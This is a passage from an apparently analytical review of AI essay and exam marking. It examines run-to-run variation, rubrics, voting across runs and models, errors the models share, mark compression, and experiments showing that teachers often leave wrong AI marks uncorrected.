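However, this argument holds only if the model grades each student's work once. When students can ask for another run, those who know about the variation, can afford a fee or are confident enough to complain will get more runs than the rest. A tutor who reruns the model only when a mark looks surprising causes a similar problem, because who gets a second run then depends on the tutor's expectations. In both cases, the final grades are biased even though the error in each run is random.

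Some defenders of human marking reply that disagreement between two examiners is not really error. Ofqual's 2014 review of double marking accepts that examiners can have legitimate differences of opinion and that a student may not have one true score. One historian may value a bold argument and another careful use of sources, and both can defend their marks. Two runs of a model that differ only because of a random draw do not reflect any such difference of opinion. The reply has some force, but it does not cover the Californian readers, who disagreed with themselves.

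Random variation matters less when marks are combined into a degree. If eight essays count equally, it falls from 1.5 marks on a single essay to about 0.5 in the student's average, and the share of students whose grade would change between two complete sets of runs drops from 15% to roughly 5%. Dracup found that human leniency and severity also partly cancel out, because different people mark different units. But a single model's tendency to mark strong work down does not cancel out. By Kay and colleagues' estimate, a student whose eight essays would each get 80 from a human marker would average about 67 from ChatGPT and miss a First.

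## Repeated scoring, several models, and the errors they leave

A university can make AI marks much steadier by fixing the model and its settings, writing more exact criteria or combining several runs. It can also have people mark the answers on which the runs disagree. These remedies work well against random variation but do much less to correct errors that a model makes on every run, such as marking strong essays too low. Models from different companies share many of those errors.

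### Fixed settings and exact criteria

The easiest way to reduce variation between runs is to use the same dated version of a model for every script, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0. Several leading models no longer accept that temperature, and their marks can vary a lot. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI models marked the programming homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of 0, gave 15 students the same total every time, and no student's totals differed by more than 1 point. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave only 3 students the same total every time, and its totals for a single student differed by up to 5 points. The two models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not fully explain why GPT-5's marks varied more.

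More exact criteria can help with any model. García-Varela, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) tested this at an engineering school in Chile in *ChatGPT as a Stable and Fair Tool for Automated Essay Scoring*. They first had ChatGPT-4o mark one student's answer to a short marketing quiz in ten separate chats, without giving it any criteria. It judged the answer on five or six qualities each time, but not always the same ones, and the grade varied. When given the teacher's rubric (a set of marking criteria), it applied all five criteria every time, but in two chats it also added others, such as clarity, and both times the grade changed. The researchers then defined each criterion in detail, wrote sample answers for every possible score, fixed the format of the reply and ruled out any other criteria. With these changes, all ten chats gave the same grade.

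Some other students' answers still got different grades from chat to chat, so the researchers turned each criterion into a decision table, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a score. They kept revising their materials until ten students each got the same grade in five chats. OpenAI then updated ChatGPT-4o between 12 and 13 February 2025. Several grades changed even though the prompts had not changed, and two of the ten students no longer got the same grade every time.

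After the update, the researchers tested 20 students on the first quiz and another 20 on a new one, with five chats for each student:

| Materials | Same grade every time | Two different grades | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quiz, decision tables and examples | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| First quiz, decision tables only | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| New quiz, decision tables written by another OpenAI model | 11 | 8 | 1 |

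The examples seem to help, but 20 students are too few to be sure, and the researchers had fitted the examples to ten of those students' answers. A version with only three examples per score did worse than one with no examples.

García-Varela and colleagues also credit a low temperature, but they tried to set it by writing "temperature: 0.1" in the prompt. A line in a chat message doesn't change how the software draws tokens, so the study supports using exact criteria but not a low temperature. The study also tests only whether grades repeat, so "fair" in its title means that the same answer gets the same grade, whether or not a teacher would have given it.

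Yes-or-no criteria also made the geometry marks highly repeatable, according to Schaus and Ronval, except where the model had to judge an open-ended proof.

Better-worded criteria can make marks more accurate as well as more consistent. In a programming course at the University of Amsterdam, one criterion took off a point unless the student explicitly mentioned division by zero, and GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that "you cannot divide by 0". Korthals, Akrong and colleagues reworded the criterion to accept any such explanation, as they report in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026). The share of wrong scores on that question fell from 45% to 14%, though they had also switched to other models.

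### Averaging and voting over runs

If criteria and settings still leave some variation, a university can run the model several times and combine the results. Suppose the marks for one essay have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs. The sum of $k$ independent runs has a variance of $ks^2$, so their average has a variance of $s^2/k$ and a standard deviation, usually called the standard error, of

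$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With $s$ = 1.5, the average of four runs has a standard error of 0.75 marks, and the average of nine has 0.5. In the earlier example of 200 students, about 31 would change grade if the model marked everything again. If the university used the average of four runs and then repeated the whole exercise, about 15 would change grade, and with nine runs about 10. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so the first few runs reduce it most.

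Before it sees the marks, the university has to choose how to combine the runs. Suppose five runs give the 1848 essay 58, 58, 61, 62 and 64. The mean is 60.6, the median is 61 and the most common mark is 58. If the grade boundary is 60, the student's grade depends on which of these the university uses.

Voting suits yes-or-no criteria better than marks out of 100, where five runs may give five different marks. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024), a model marked each physics answer five times against three yes-or-no criteria. The researchers kept the most frequent combination for each answer, such as yes, no, yes. The final results for the whole class usually matched none of the five runs, because each run had its own odd decisions, which the vote removed.

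A majority vote across repeated runs only makes the model's most common judgment more likely. If each run has a probability $p$ of being right on a yes-or-no criterion, a majority of three independent runs is right with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. Voting raises an accuracy of 90% to 97%. But if the model misreads a particular student's answer and is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 35%.

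Averaging has the same limit. If an essay deserves 75 and the model's marks for it average 65, more runs bring the result closer to 65. If the marks also vary randomly around 65, typically by 1.5, the typical error is $\sqrt{10^2 + 1.5^2}$, or 10.1 marks, for one run and 10.0 for the average of nine.

### Sending uncertain answers to a person

When the runs disagree about an answer, the university can have a person mark it. Korthals and colleagues tested such a procedure, called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation), on the work of 46 graduate students in the Amsterdam course. The students answered 130 questions across five assignments, some in code and some in words. Each answer could score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

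The procedure had four steps:

1. A model scored each answer 20 times.
2. The most frequent score became the provisional score, and its share of the 20 runs became the model's "certainty".
3. The procedure flagged every answer with a certainty below 0.7, meaning that fewer than 14 runs agreed.
4. A human score replaced the provisional score for each flagged answer.

The researchers set the threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four. For each version of the procedure, they looked for the threshold with the highest value of

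$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of wrong scores that the procedure flagged, $FP$ the number of right scores it flagged, and $FN$ the number of wrong scores it missed. The median best threshold was 0.7.

Four of the researchers scored the answers themselves, although one covered only two assignments, and their most frequent score for each answer counted as correct. Single runs of the models were often too harsh, and voting reduced this but did not eliminate it. Voting across three small OpenAI models left some students' grades as much as 3.2 points too low on the Dutch ten-point scale. After human scores replaced the flagged ones, 84% to 91% of assignment grades fell within the range of the human grades, and none was more than 0.4 points outside it. People would have spent 26% to 58% less time marking.

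Flagging worked less well when any one of the small models was used alone. A model often gave the same wrong score in nearly every run, so the procedure missed the error. Using one model saved more time, in some cases over 80%, but left some grades up to 1.9 points outside the human range.

The procedure also conflicts with the advice to use a temperature of 0. If every run gives the same score, certainty is always 100% and the procedure flags nothing. The researchers could adjust the randomness of only one model, and its votes were more accurate with more randomness. Varying the runs by shuffling the criteria or telling the model to be strict or lenient had little effect, and using prompts in several languages made scores slightly worse.

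Korthals and colleagues later repeated the test with larger models and seven runs each. They calculated a course grade for every student from the last four assignments:

| Model | Grades in human range, one run | Voting | Voting and human regrading | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 78% | 87% | about 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 17% | 39% | about 85% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0% | 0% | 13% | about 50% |
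| All three together | – | 24% | 96% | about 40% |

Without human help, the three models together did far worse than GPT-5 alone, because the two weaker models outvoted it. With human help, the three models together did best, because their disagreements sent many more answers to a person, including some that GPT-5 had consistently scored wrongly.

The figures somewhat overstate the benefit of human regrading. The researchers didn't have anyone regrade the flagged answers, but replaced each flagged score with one that a randomly chosen member of the group had already given. The same people's scores defined the correct range, so replacing more scores almost automatically brings the grades closer to it. The group had also scored the answers without seeing a model's score, which real reviewers may not do. Results from one small programming course with a five-point scale are also weak evidence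 about essay grading.

### Steady marks on 761 psychology assignments

The most thorough test on university essays, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026), used 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. All had counted towards a degree, and academics had marked them in the usual way. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same work in March 2026 at temperature 0, without seeing any marked examples.

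The researchers used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and the other 608 to test it. They compared 27 prompts, which combined three options for each of three features:

- **Criteria:** none, a short description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric.
- **Past marks:** no information, the share of earlier assignments in each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle.
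- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion before the overall mark, or choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

To measure repeatability, they had each model mark 165 assignments five times:

| Model | ICC | Standard deviation of one assignment's marks | Same degree class in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.999 | 0.01 | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 98.2% |
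| GPT-5.4 | 0.968 | 0.73 | 86.7% |

These essay marks are among the steadiest in any study. Only 1 of the 165 assignments changed class with Gemini and 3 with Claude, though 22 did with GPT-5.4. The universities' marking scales probably help a little, because they allow only certain marks (62, 65 or 68 in the 60s, for example), which rules out small changes.

Agreement with the human marks was much weaker. The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

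$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared gap between the AI and human marks for the same assignment, with each gap measured in steps on the marking scale. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if the AI marks were paired with the human marks at random.

| University | Best QWK, one model | Best QWK, combined models | Best average error of one model | Best match with human degree class, one model |
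|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.609 (GPT-5.4) | 0.616 | 5.0 marks | 62% |
| Nottingham | 0.409 (Claude) | 0.420 | 5.1 marks | 57% |
| Manchester Met | 0.334 (Claude) | 0.345 | 8.3 marks | 37% |

Claude almost always gave the same degree class when it marked an assignment again, but at Manchester Met its class matched the human marker's for little more than a third of assignments.

At Cambridge, GPT-5.4's marks had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, which is within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that Dracup found between human markers on compulsory psychology units. The best single-model figures at the other two universities, 0.46 and 0.43, are just below that range.

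All three models compressed their marks. When one assignment had a human mark 10 higher than another, the AI marks were on average only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. The errors were therefore largest at the ends of the scale:

| Human mark | Average error of the AI marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First) | −11.9 |

Some of this would also happen with a second human marker. If two people's marks are equally spread out and correlate at 0.7, a 10-mark difference from one corresponds to an average difference of 7 from the other. But the AI difference of 2.5 to 3 is much smaller, and the AI marks were also less spread out than the human ones at every university.

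### Prompts that did not transfer

Each model did best with a different prompt. Claude's best prompt left out the criteria and asked for a degree class first. Gemini's also left out the criteria but asked for a judgement on each criterion by name. GPT-5.4's had short descriptions of the classes and the warning about bunching. All three included the past shares of each class.

The prompt mattered most for Gemini, whose typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across prompts. GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. On average, the full rubric improved no model's accuracy and increased Gemini's error by about 1.3 marks. The warning about bunching did not help either. It made Claude slightly less accurate and lowered Claude's and GPT-5.4's marks, which were already too low.

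The two studies measured different things, although this result looks like the opposite of the Chilean one. García-Varela and colleagues wrote criteria for one short question and tested whether the model would give the same grade again. Corsi and colleagues used general descriptions of good university work and tested whether the model's mark matched a human's. A phrase such as "excellent range and command of material" leaves the hard judgement to the model, even in a long description.

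Prompts that worked well at one university often did poorly at another. Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers had only 27 Cambridge assignments for choosing prompts. A single department may face the same problem, because it may have no more assignments than that to test with.

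Accuracy differed between universities even with the same models and prompts. The average error of the three models combined was about 3 marks larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, so good results at Cambridge would have been a poor guide to accuracy at Manchester Met. More of Manchester Met's assignments had human marks outside the 60s, where the models are less accurate, but this explains only 12% of the gap. Corsi and colleagues can't say whether the rest comes from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking, because each assignment had only one human mark.

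### Why averaging three models barely helped

The usual argument for averaging marks from a panel of models is that, if their errors are independent, one model's harshness on an essay may cancel another's leniency. But the weighted average that Corsi and colleagues tested was statistically no better than the best single model at any of the three universities. Averaging still reduced the risk of choosing a worse model, since the best one differed between universities and nobody could have known in advance which it would be.

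The reason is that the models made similar errors. Let $s$ now be the standard deviation of one model's errors across assignments, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The sum of $k$ errors has $k$ variances of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\frac{ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

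If the errors are independent, $r$ is 0 and the formula reduces to $s^2/k$. As $k$ grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, so adding models cannot reduce the variance below $rs^2$.

Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the models' errors after allowing for the human mark, in effect comparing assignments that people had given the same mark. At $r$ = 0.75, averaging three models removes only about 17% of the error variance. The typical error, which is the square root of that variance, falls by about 9%.

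Even that is optimistic for the total error, because adjusting for the human mark removes the errors due to compression, which all three models share. Without that adjustment, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.93.

| Number of models | Variance left, $r$ = 0 | Variance left, $r$ = 0.75 | Variance left, $r$ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 83% | 94% |
| 9 | 11% | 78% | 92% |
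| No limit | 0% | 75% | 91% |

The actual marks fit the last column. At Manchester Met, the combined marks had an average squared error only about 5% lower than the average for the three models separately.

Agreement among models can also be falsely reassuring. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the human markers. If Claude gives an essay 64 and a second model gives it 65, the tutor has learned little about whether it deserves a First.

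The same problem appears outside education. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had already judged each pair. To express the correlation as a number of independent votes, Kohli used

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

which is the formula above turned upside down. On the main dataset, the correlation was 0.39 and the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model managed 71.8%. Independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. By the same formula, the three essay markers with $r$ = 0.75 are worth 1.2 votes.

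Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using a different type of software may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge. Both kinds tended not to award top levels, which is one of several possible causes of the shared errors.

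In the Amsterdam course, by contrast, disagreement between models was a useful warning of errors. Those models differed greatly in skill, and most of the criteria concerned definite features of an answer, so the models often disagreed when one of them was wrong. On the psychology essays, the models mostly erred in the same direction. Comparing runs would have helped even less there, because Gemini changed the degree class of only one assignment in 165.

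### Correcting the marks afterwards

Since the errors follow a pattern, a university could try to correct them by adjusting the marks. This helps when a model is too harsh overall. Corsi and colleagues used the separate set of assignments to calculate a correction of 3.9 marks for Claude. Adding it to every mark cut Claude's average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks and raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46.

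Compression is much harder to correct. The obvious approach is to stretch the marks away from the middle until they are as spread out as human marks. This separates strong work from weak work, but it also magnifies every other error. Suppose a model gives 64 and 66 to two essays that both deserve 68. If the university doubles each mark's distance from 61, the essays get 67 and 71, and only one is a First. For Claude, stretching raised the average error back up to 7.6 marks, but a university that looked only at QWK would have thought it an improvement, because QWK rose further, to 0.49.

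Marks are compressed partly because the models do not distinguish well between good and bad essays, and stretching the marks cannot correct this. A marker with little information about an essay's quality makes the smallest squared errors by staying near the middle. If the marks correlate at 0.5 with human ones, the error is smallest when a 10-mark human difference becomes an average difference of 2.5, close to what the study found. Corsi and colleagues also chose each model's prompt by its squared error, which may have favoured compressed marks.

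### Repeatable marks and valid marks

Repeatability does not make a mark valid. Gemini's marks were almost perfectly repeatable, with an ICC of 0.999, but they fell in a different degree class from the human marks for about two thirds of the assignments at Manchester Met.

There is also some evidence that the models reward different things from human markers. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, such as its length and the variety of its vocabulary. The combined AI marks were associated with 20 of them and the human marks with only 5. Some of this difference may arise because AI marks are less noisy, which makes weak links easier to detect. But texts with more complex sentences tended to get higher AI marks, while sentence complexity had no detectable link with human marks. If a model rewards complicated sentences, a student who writes plainly will lose marks on every run.

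A reasonable total can hide such problems because errors on separate criteria partly cancel out. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports on the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, in which the overall AI marks were fairly close to the human ones on average, but marks on individual criteria differed considerably.

The evidence is more favourable for tasks with tightly specified answers. In the Amsterdam course, a single run of GPT-5 put 74% of course grades within the human range, and no grade was more than 0.5 points outside it on the ten-point scale. Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models might make human oversight of such marking unnecessary. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, since it covers only 46 students, a quarter of whom would have received a grade outside the human range. But it does show that the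 poor results on psychology essays do not apply to all AI marking. When a criterion is factual, such as whether a program sets its working directory, a model that gives the same answer 20 times is usually right.

The psychology results are limited to one subject and three models that their providers have since replaced, and the models saw no marked examples. Corsi and colleagues recommend that each university test AI marking on its own assignments and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Such a test needs plenty of very weak and very strong work, because if most of the sample has human marks in the low 60s, a model that gives every essay about 62 will look accurate.

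## Whether human review catches wrong marks

Running a model repeatedly doesn't remove the errors it makes every time, so many institutions that allow AI marking require a person to check the marks. The check protects students only if that person notices a wrong mark and changes it. In recent experiments, experienced teachers left many wrong marks unchanged, even when a checklist beside the work showed what mark the work deserved.

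### Five ways to combine a person and a model

Williamson's working paper for Ofqual compares five ways of using AI in marking. The last column of this table assumes that one person would otherwise mark every script.

| Design | What the person sees | How a wrong mark can survive | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks everything and a person checks a sample | The sampled scripts and their AI marks | The script isn't in the sample, or the checker accepts the mark | A lot |
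| AI marks everything and a person reviews everything | Every script and its AI mark | The reviewer accepts the mark or moves it only part of the way | Little or none if the review is thorough |
| AI and a person mark separately, and someone examines large differences | Every script, without its AI mark | Both make the same mistake, or the difference is too small to count | None, unless the AI replaces a second human marker |
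| AI marks most scripts and people mark flagged ones | Only the flagged scripts | The mark is wrong but nothing flags it | A lot, if there are few flags |
| AI marks some criteria and a person marks the others | Every script, for some of the criteria | Nobody checks the AI's criteria | Some, though the person still has to read the script |

Checking a sample works best for faults that affect many scripts. In the Bar-Ilan code exam, the AI wrongly took off points in 148 of 216 reviews, so a sample of five would almost certainly have included such an error. Scattered errors are harder to find. If 10 of 200 essays have badly wrong marks and a tutor checks 20, the sample has about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten, and on average it includes only one. If the tutor notices 60% of the wrong marks in the sample, the chance of finding any drops below one half.

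Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark everything after a checker finds a wrong mark. Re-marking only the affected scripts takes less work, but it means judging some students by slightly different criteria from the rest. Having people mark only flagged scripts creates the same problem, except on questions with objectively right answers.

It also matters how work is chosen for human review. AlGhamdi, whose AI marks for computer graphics exams averaged 0.68 out of 20 higher than the human marks, sensibly concludes that AI can assist instructors but shouldn't replace them for students near a grade boundary. However, if the AI marks first, its mark determines who appears to be near a boundary. An essay that deserves 74 but gets 62 is well below the First boundary at 70, so it wouldn't be reviewed as a borderline First.

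Splitting the criteria between a tutor and the model treats all students alike. For the 1848 essay, the tutor could judge the argument and leave the referencing to the model. Williamson warns that the two sets of marks need careful combining, because a student may get credit twice for the same strength. For example, one well-organised paragraph could earn marks from the tutor for clear argument and from the model for clear structure.

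### Deliberately wrong marks for 1,339 teachers

Reviewing every mark relies on reviewers being willing to overrule the AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a subject they taught, a checklist showing which of its five parts were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

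The suggested mark was always wrong by 3 points. It was too low in the harsh version, where four of the five parts were right and the work deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one part was right and the work deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to one version. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

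The outcome measure was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|$$

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
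| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed that an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the marks. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the difference was 0.30, which is the widely quoted 22% of the average gap under the "colleague" label. Without the adjustment, the averages differed by 0.20, or about 14%.

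The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis, however, found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The label had a small effect compared with the errors that remained under either label. The suggested mark was 3 points off, and after the teachers' review the average mark was still 1.4 to 1.9 points off, although the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. Lenient errors were more likely to remain than harsh ones. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates regardless of the source, but those rates were low.

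Some of this is probably *anchoring*, the influence of a number someone has already seen on their later judgement. The experiment can't show how much, because no group marked the exercise without a suggested mark. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for not giving 8 to work with four of five parts right.

The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those less confident with technology. These results are only weak evidence that the effect differs between groups, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the two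 effects is not significant. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution about the differences.

Their explanation is that harshness makes an AI look competent, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. But teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation, even though the gap was smaller in the harsh version. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have been justifying those marks.

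Teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, but this general distrust of AI did not protect students from its grading mistakes. Megalokonomou told Dolan, for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), that the distrust "didn't make them more vigilant".

The experiment was a vignette study, a short survey about an invented situation, which limits what it can show about real marking. The median teacher finished in about seven minutes, marked one exercise and had no real student to worry about. Real reviewers have no checklist, may have a hundred scripts to mark and can be tired, but they also know that the result matters. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and time pressure could make reviewers rely on the AI more or judge more independently. The experiment also tested only one size of error, far larger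 than the usual variation between runs.

Two later experiments registered by members of the team add the missing group of teachers who see no AI mark. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025) also tests whether a short explanation helps teachers reject wrong marks. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali plan to give some of their 3,000 teachers an assistant designed to be fair and others one designed to be harsh. Neither registration includes results.

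Models mark too harshly often enough for this to matter. In the psychology study by Corsi and colleagues, models marked First-class work about 12 marks too low. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports average AI marks of 52 to 54 for physics essays that people had given 66, unless the models saw marked examples. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model often found real mistakes in mathematical proofs but penalised them more heavily than teaching assistants did. A reviewer may find such a mark especially convincing because the mistake is real.

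### Reviewing marks from working systems

Teachers also miss errors that real AI systems make. In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) studied 14 teachers, with an average of 12 years' experience, who marked answers to primary-school maths questions. Teachers could mark each answer unaided or look at the AI's mark and then accept or change it. The AI labelled its confidence high or low and gave either a short summary of its reasons or a step-by-step explanation with the relevant marking rules.

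Teachers who looked at a wrong AI mark changed it only 57% to 69% of the time. They also changed some marks that were right. Review can therefore increase the number of wrong marks if the AI is already accurate. Let $e$ be the share of AI marks that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong marks that reviewers change and $f$ the share of right marks that they change. If every change to a wrong mark corrects it, review reduces the number of errors only when $ec$ is greater than $(1-e)f$, or

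$$e > \frac{f}{c+f}$$

| Explanation and confidence label | Wrong marks changed ($c$) | Right marks changed ($f$) | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, high | 57% | 5% | 8% |
| Step by step, low | 62% | 14% | 18% |
| Summary, high | 64% | 13% | 17% |
| Summary, low | 69% | 36% | 34% |

Suppose the AI gets 50 marks out of 1,000 wrong. With step-by-step explanations and high confidence, reviewers would correct about 28 of them but change about 48 of the 950 right marks to wrong ones, leaving about 70 wrong. These rates come from a small study in which teachers chose which AI marks to look at, so they may not hold elsewhere. But they suggest that reviewers should spend their time on marks that are likely to be wrong.

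When teachers saw step-by-step explanations, they changed fewer correct marks to wrong ones, but they also left more wrong marks uncorrected. One teacher reasoned that the mark was probably right because the AI had used the correct rubric, but an explanation can cite the right rule and still apply it wrongly.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports the most encouraging experiment. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students before seeing the AI's scores, confidence and explanations. They could then revise their marks. Agreement with the official marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for the trainees and from 0.71 to 0.77 for the experienced teachers. The experienced teachers' improvement was not statistically significant, with only five people in the group.

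The AI alone scored 0.73, so the trainees would have done better to accept its marks than to revise their own. The experienced teachers did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. No group reviewed its marks without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The experienced teachers reported saving time, but they had marked every essay in full before seeing the AI's scores, so the whole procedure can't have been faster than marking alone.

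*CoGrader* (2025) provides some evidence that reviewers don't simply accept what the AI produces. Twelve instructors and teaching assistants used the tool to grade five data visualisation reports, and changed about 64% of the AI's scores and comments on criteria they had chosen to judge themselves. That rate is high, but it includes edits to comments as well as scores, and people grading five reports in a research session can take more care than a tutor grading a hundred. Even after these changes, the reviewers disagreed, giving one report grades from C to A−. Since nobody graded without the tool, the study doesn't show whether AI made the marks better or worse.

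Experts can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that showing AI predictions to radiologists did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted the predictions. The researchers conclude that it is usually better to give a case to a person alone or to the AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. This favours sending flagged scripts to people who can't see the AI's mark, although reading X-rays is very different from judging essays.

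### Reviewers see only one run

Even a careful reviewer cannot tell from one AI mark that another run would have given a different one. When the 1848 essay gets 58 in one run and 64 in another, each with matching comments, a tutor who sees only the 58 cannot know about the 64. If both marks are defensible, the tutor has no reason to reject whichever one they see.

Review reduces this variation only as far as the reviewer moves away from the AI's mark. Let $h$ be the mark the tutor would have given alone, $a$ the AI's mark and $w$ the strength of its pull, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete acceptance. The final mark is

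$$h + w(a-h)$$

If $h$ is 61 and $w$ is 0.5, an AI mark of 58 leads to a final mark of 59.5, and an AI mark of 64 leads to 62.5. With a grade boundary at 60, the grade still depends on which run the tutor saw.

Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, tested two widely used grading tools and found considerable variation for identical inputs. They conclude that such tools are suitable at most as an aid under critical human supervision. A reviewer may catch an indefensible mark, but won't see the variation unless the software marks each student's work several times and shows all the marks.

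### The efficiency dilemma

A tutor can only tell that a 62 should have been a 74 by reading the essay and deciding what it deserves, which is most of the work of marking it. If 200 essays take 15 minutes each, marking them takes 50 hours. Reviewing each for three minutes would cut this to 10 hours, but a tutor can't assess a long essay properly in that time. Shorter reviews save more time but are less likely to catch errors. Williamson sees "no efficiency gain" in having a person review every AI-marked response.

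Reviewers also have a reason to check less carefully than they should, since approving a mark takes less effort than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

The evidence on whether AI saves teachers marking time is mixed. In the study by Uma and colleagues, unaided marking was the fastest method for questions worth one or two marks and the slowest for those worth four, where step-by-step explanations kept the time down. Teachers may have chosen to mark the easiest short answers unaided, which would make unaided marking look faster than it was. When teachers overruled the AI on longer questions, they took 15 to 20 seconds more with a summary than with a step-by-step explanation. In *Implementation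 Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a maths teacher welcomed the time saved but pointed out that unsuitable output has to be redone.

One response to the dilemma is to have the tutor and the AI mark separately, so that the tutor can't anchor on the AI's mark. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Comparing the two sets of marks could also reveal inconsistent human grading, as *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) proposes.

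This takes at least as long as ordinary marking, so it saves staff time only where a university already pays two people to mark each script. It also creates work when the marks differ. Suppose a university rechecks every assignment where the two marks are more than 10 apart. In the psychology study, the best single models differed from the human mark by an average of 5.0 marks at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Met. If the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 11% of assignments at Cambridge and 34% at Manchester Met would need rechecking.

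Many disagreements between human and AI marks would involve very strong or very weak assignments that the model had marked too close to the middle. If the human mark is nearly always better, examiners may stop taking the differences seriously. Whoever settles a disagreement should read the assignment before seeing either mark, or the marks will anchor their judgement too. Hiding which mark came from the AI would remove the effect of the label, but the marks themselves would still influence the examiner. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers who chose between unlabelled scores for ten pieces of design work preferred the teaching assistants' scores for six and the AI's for four.

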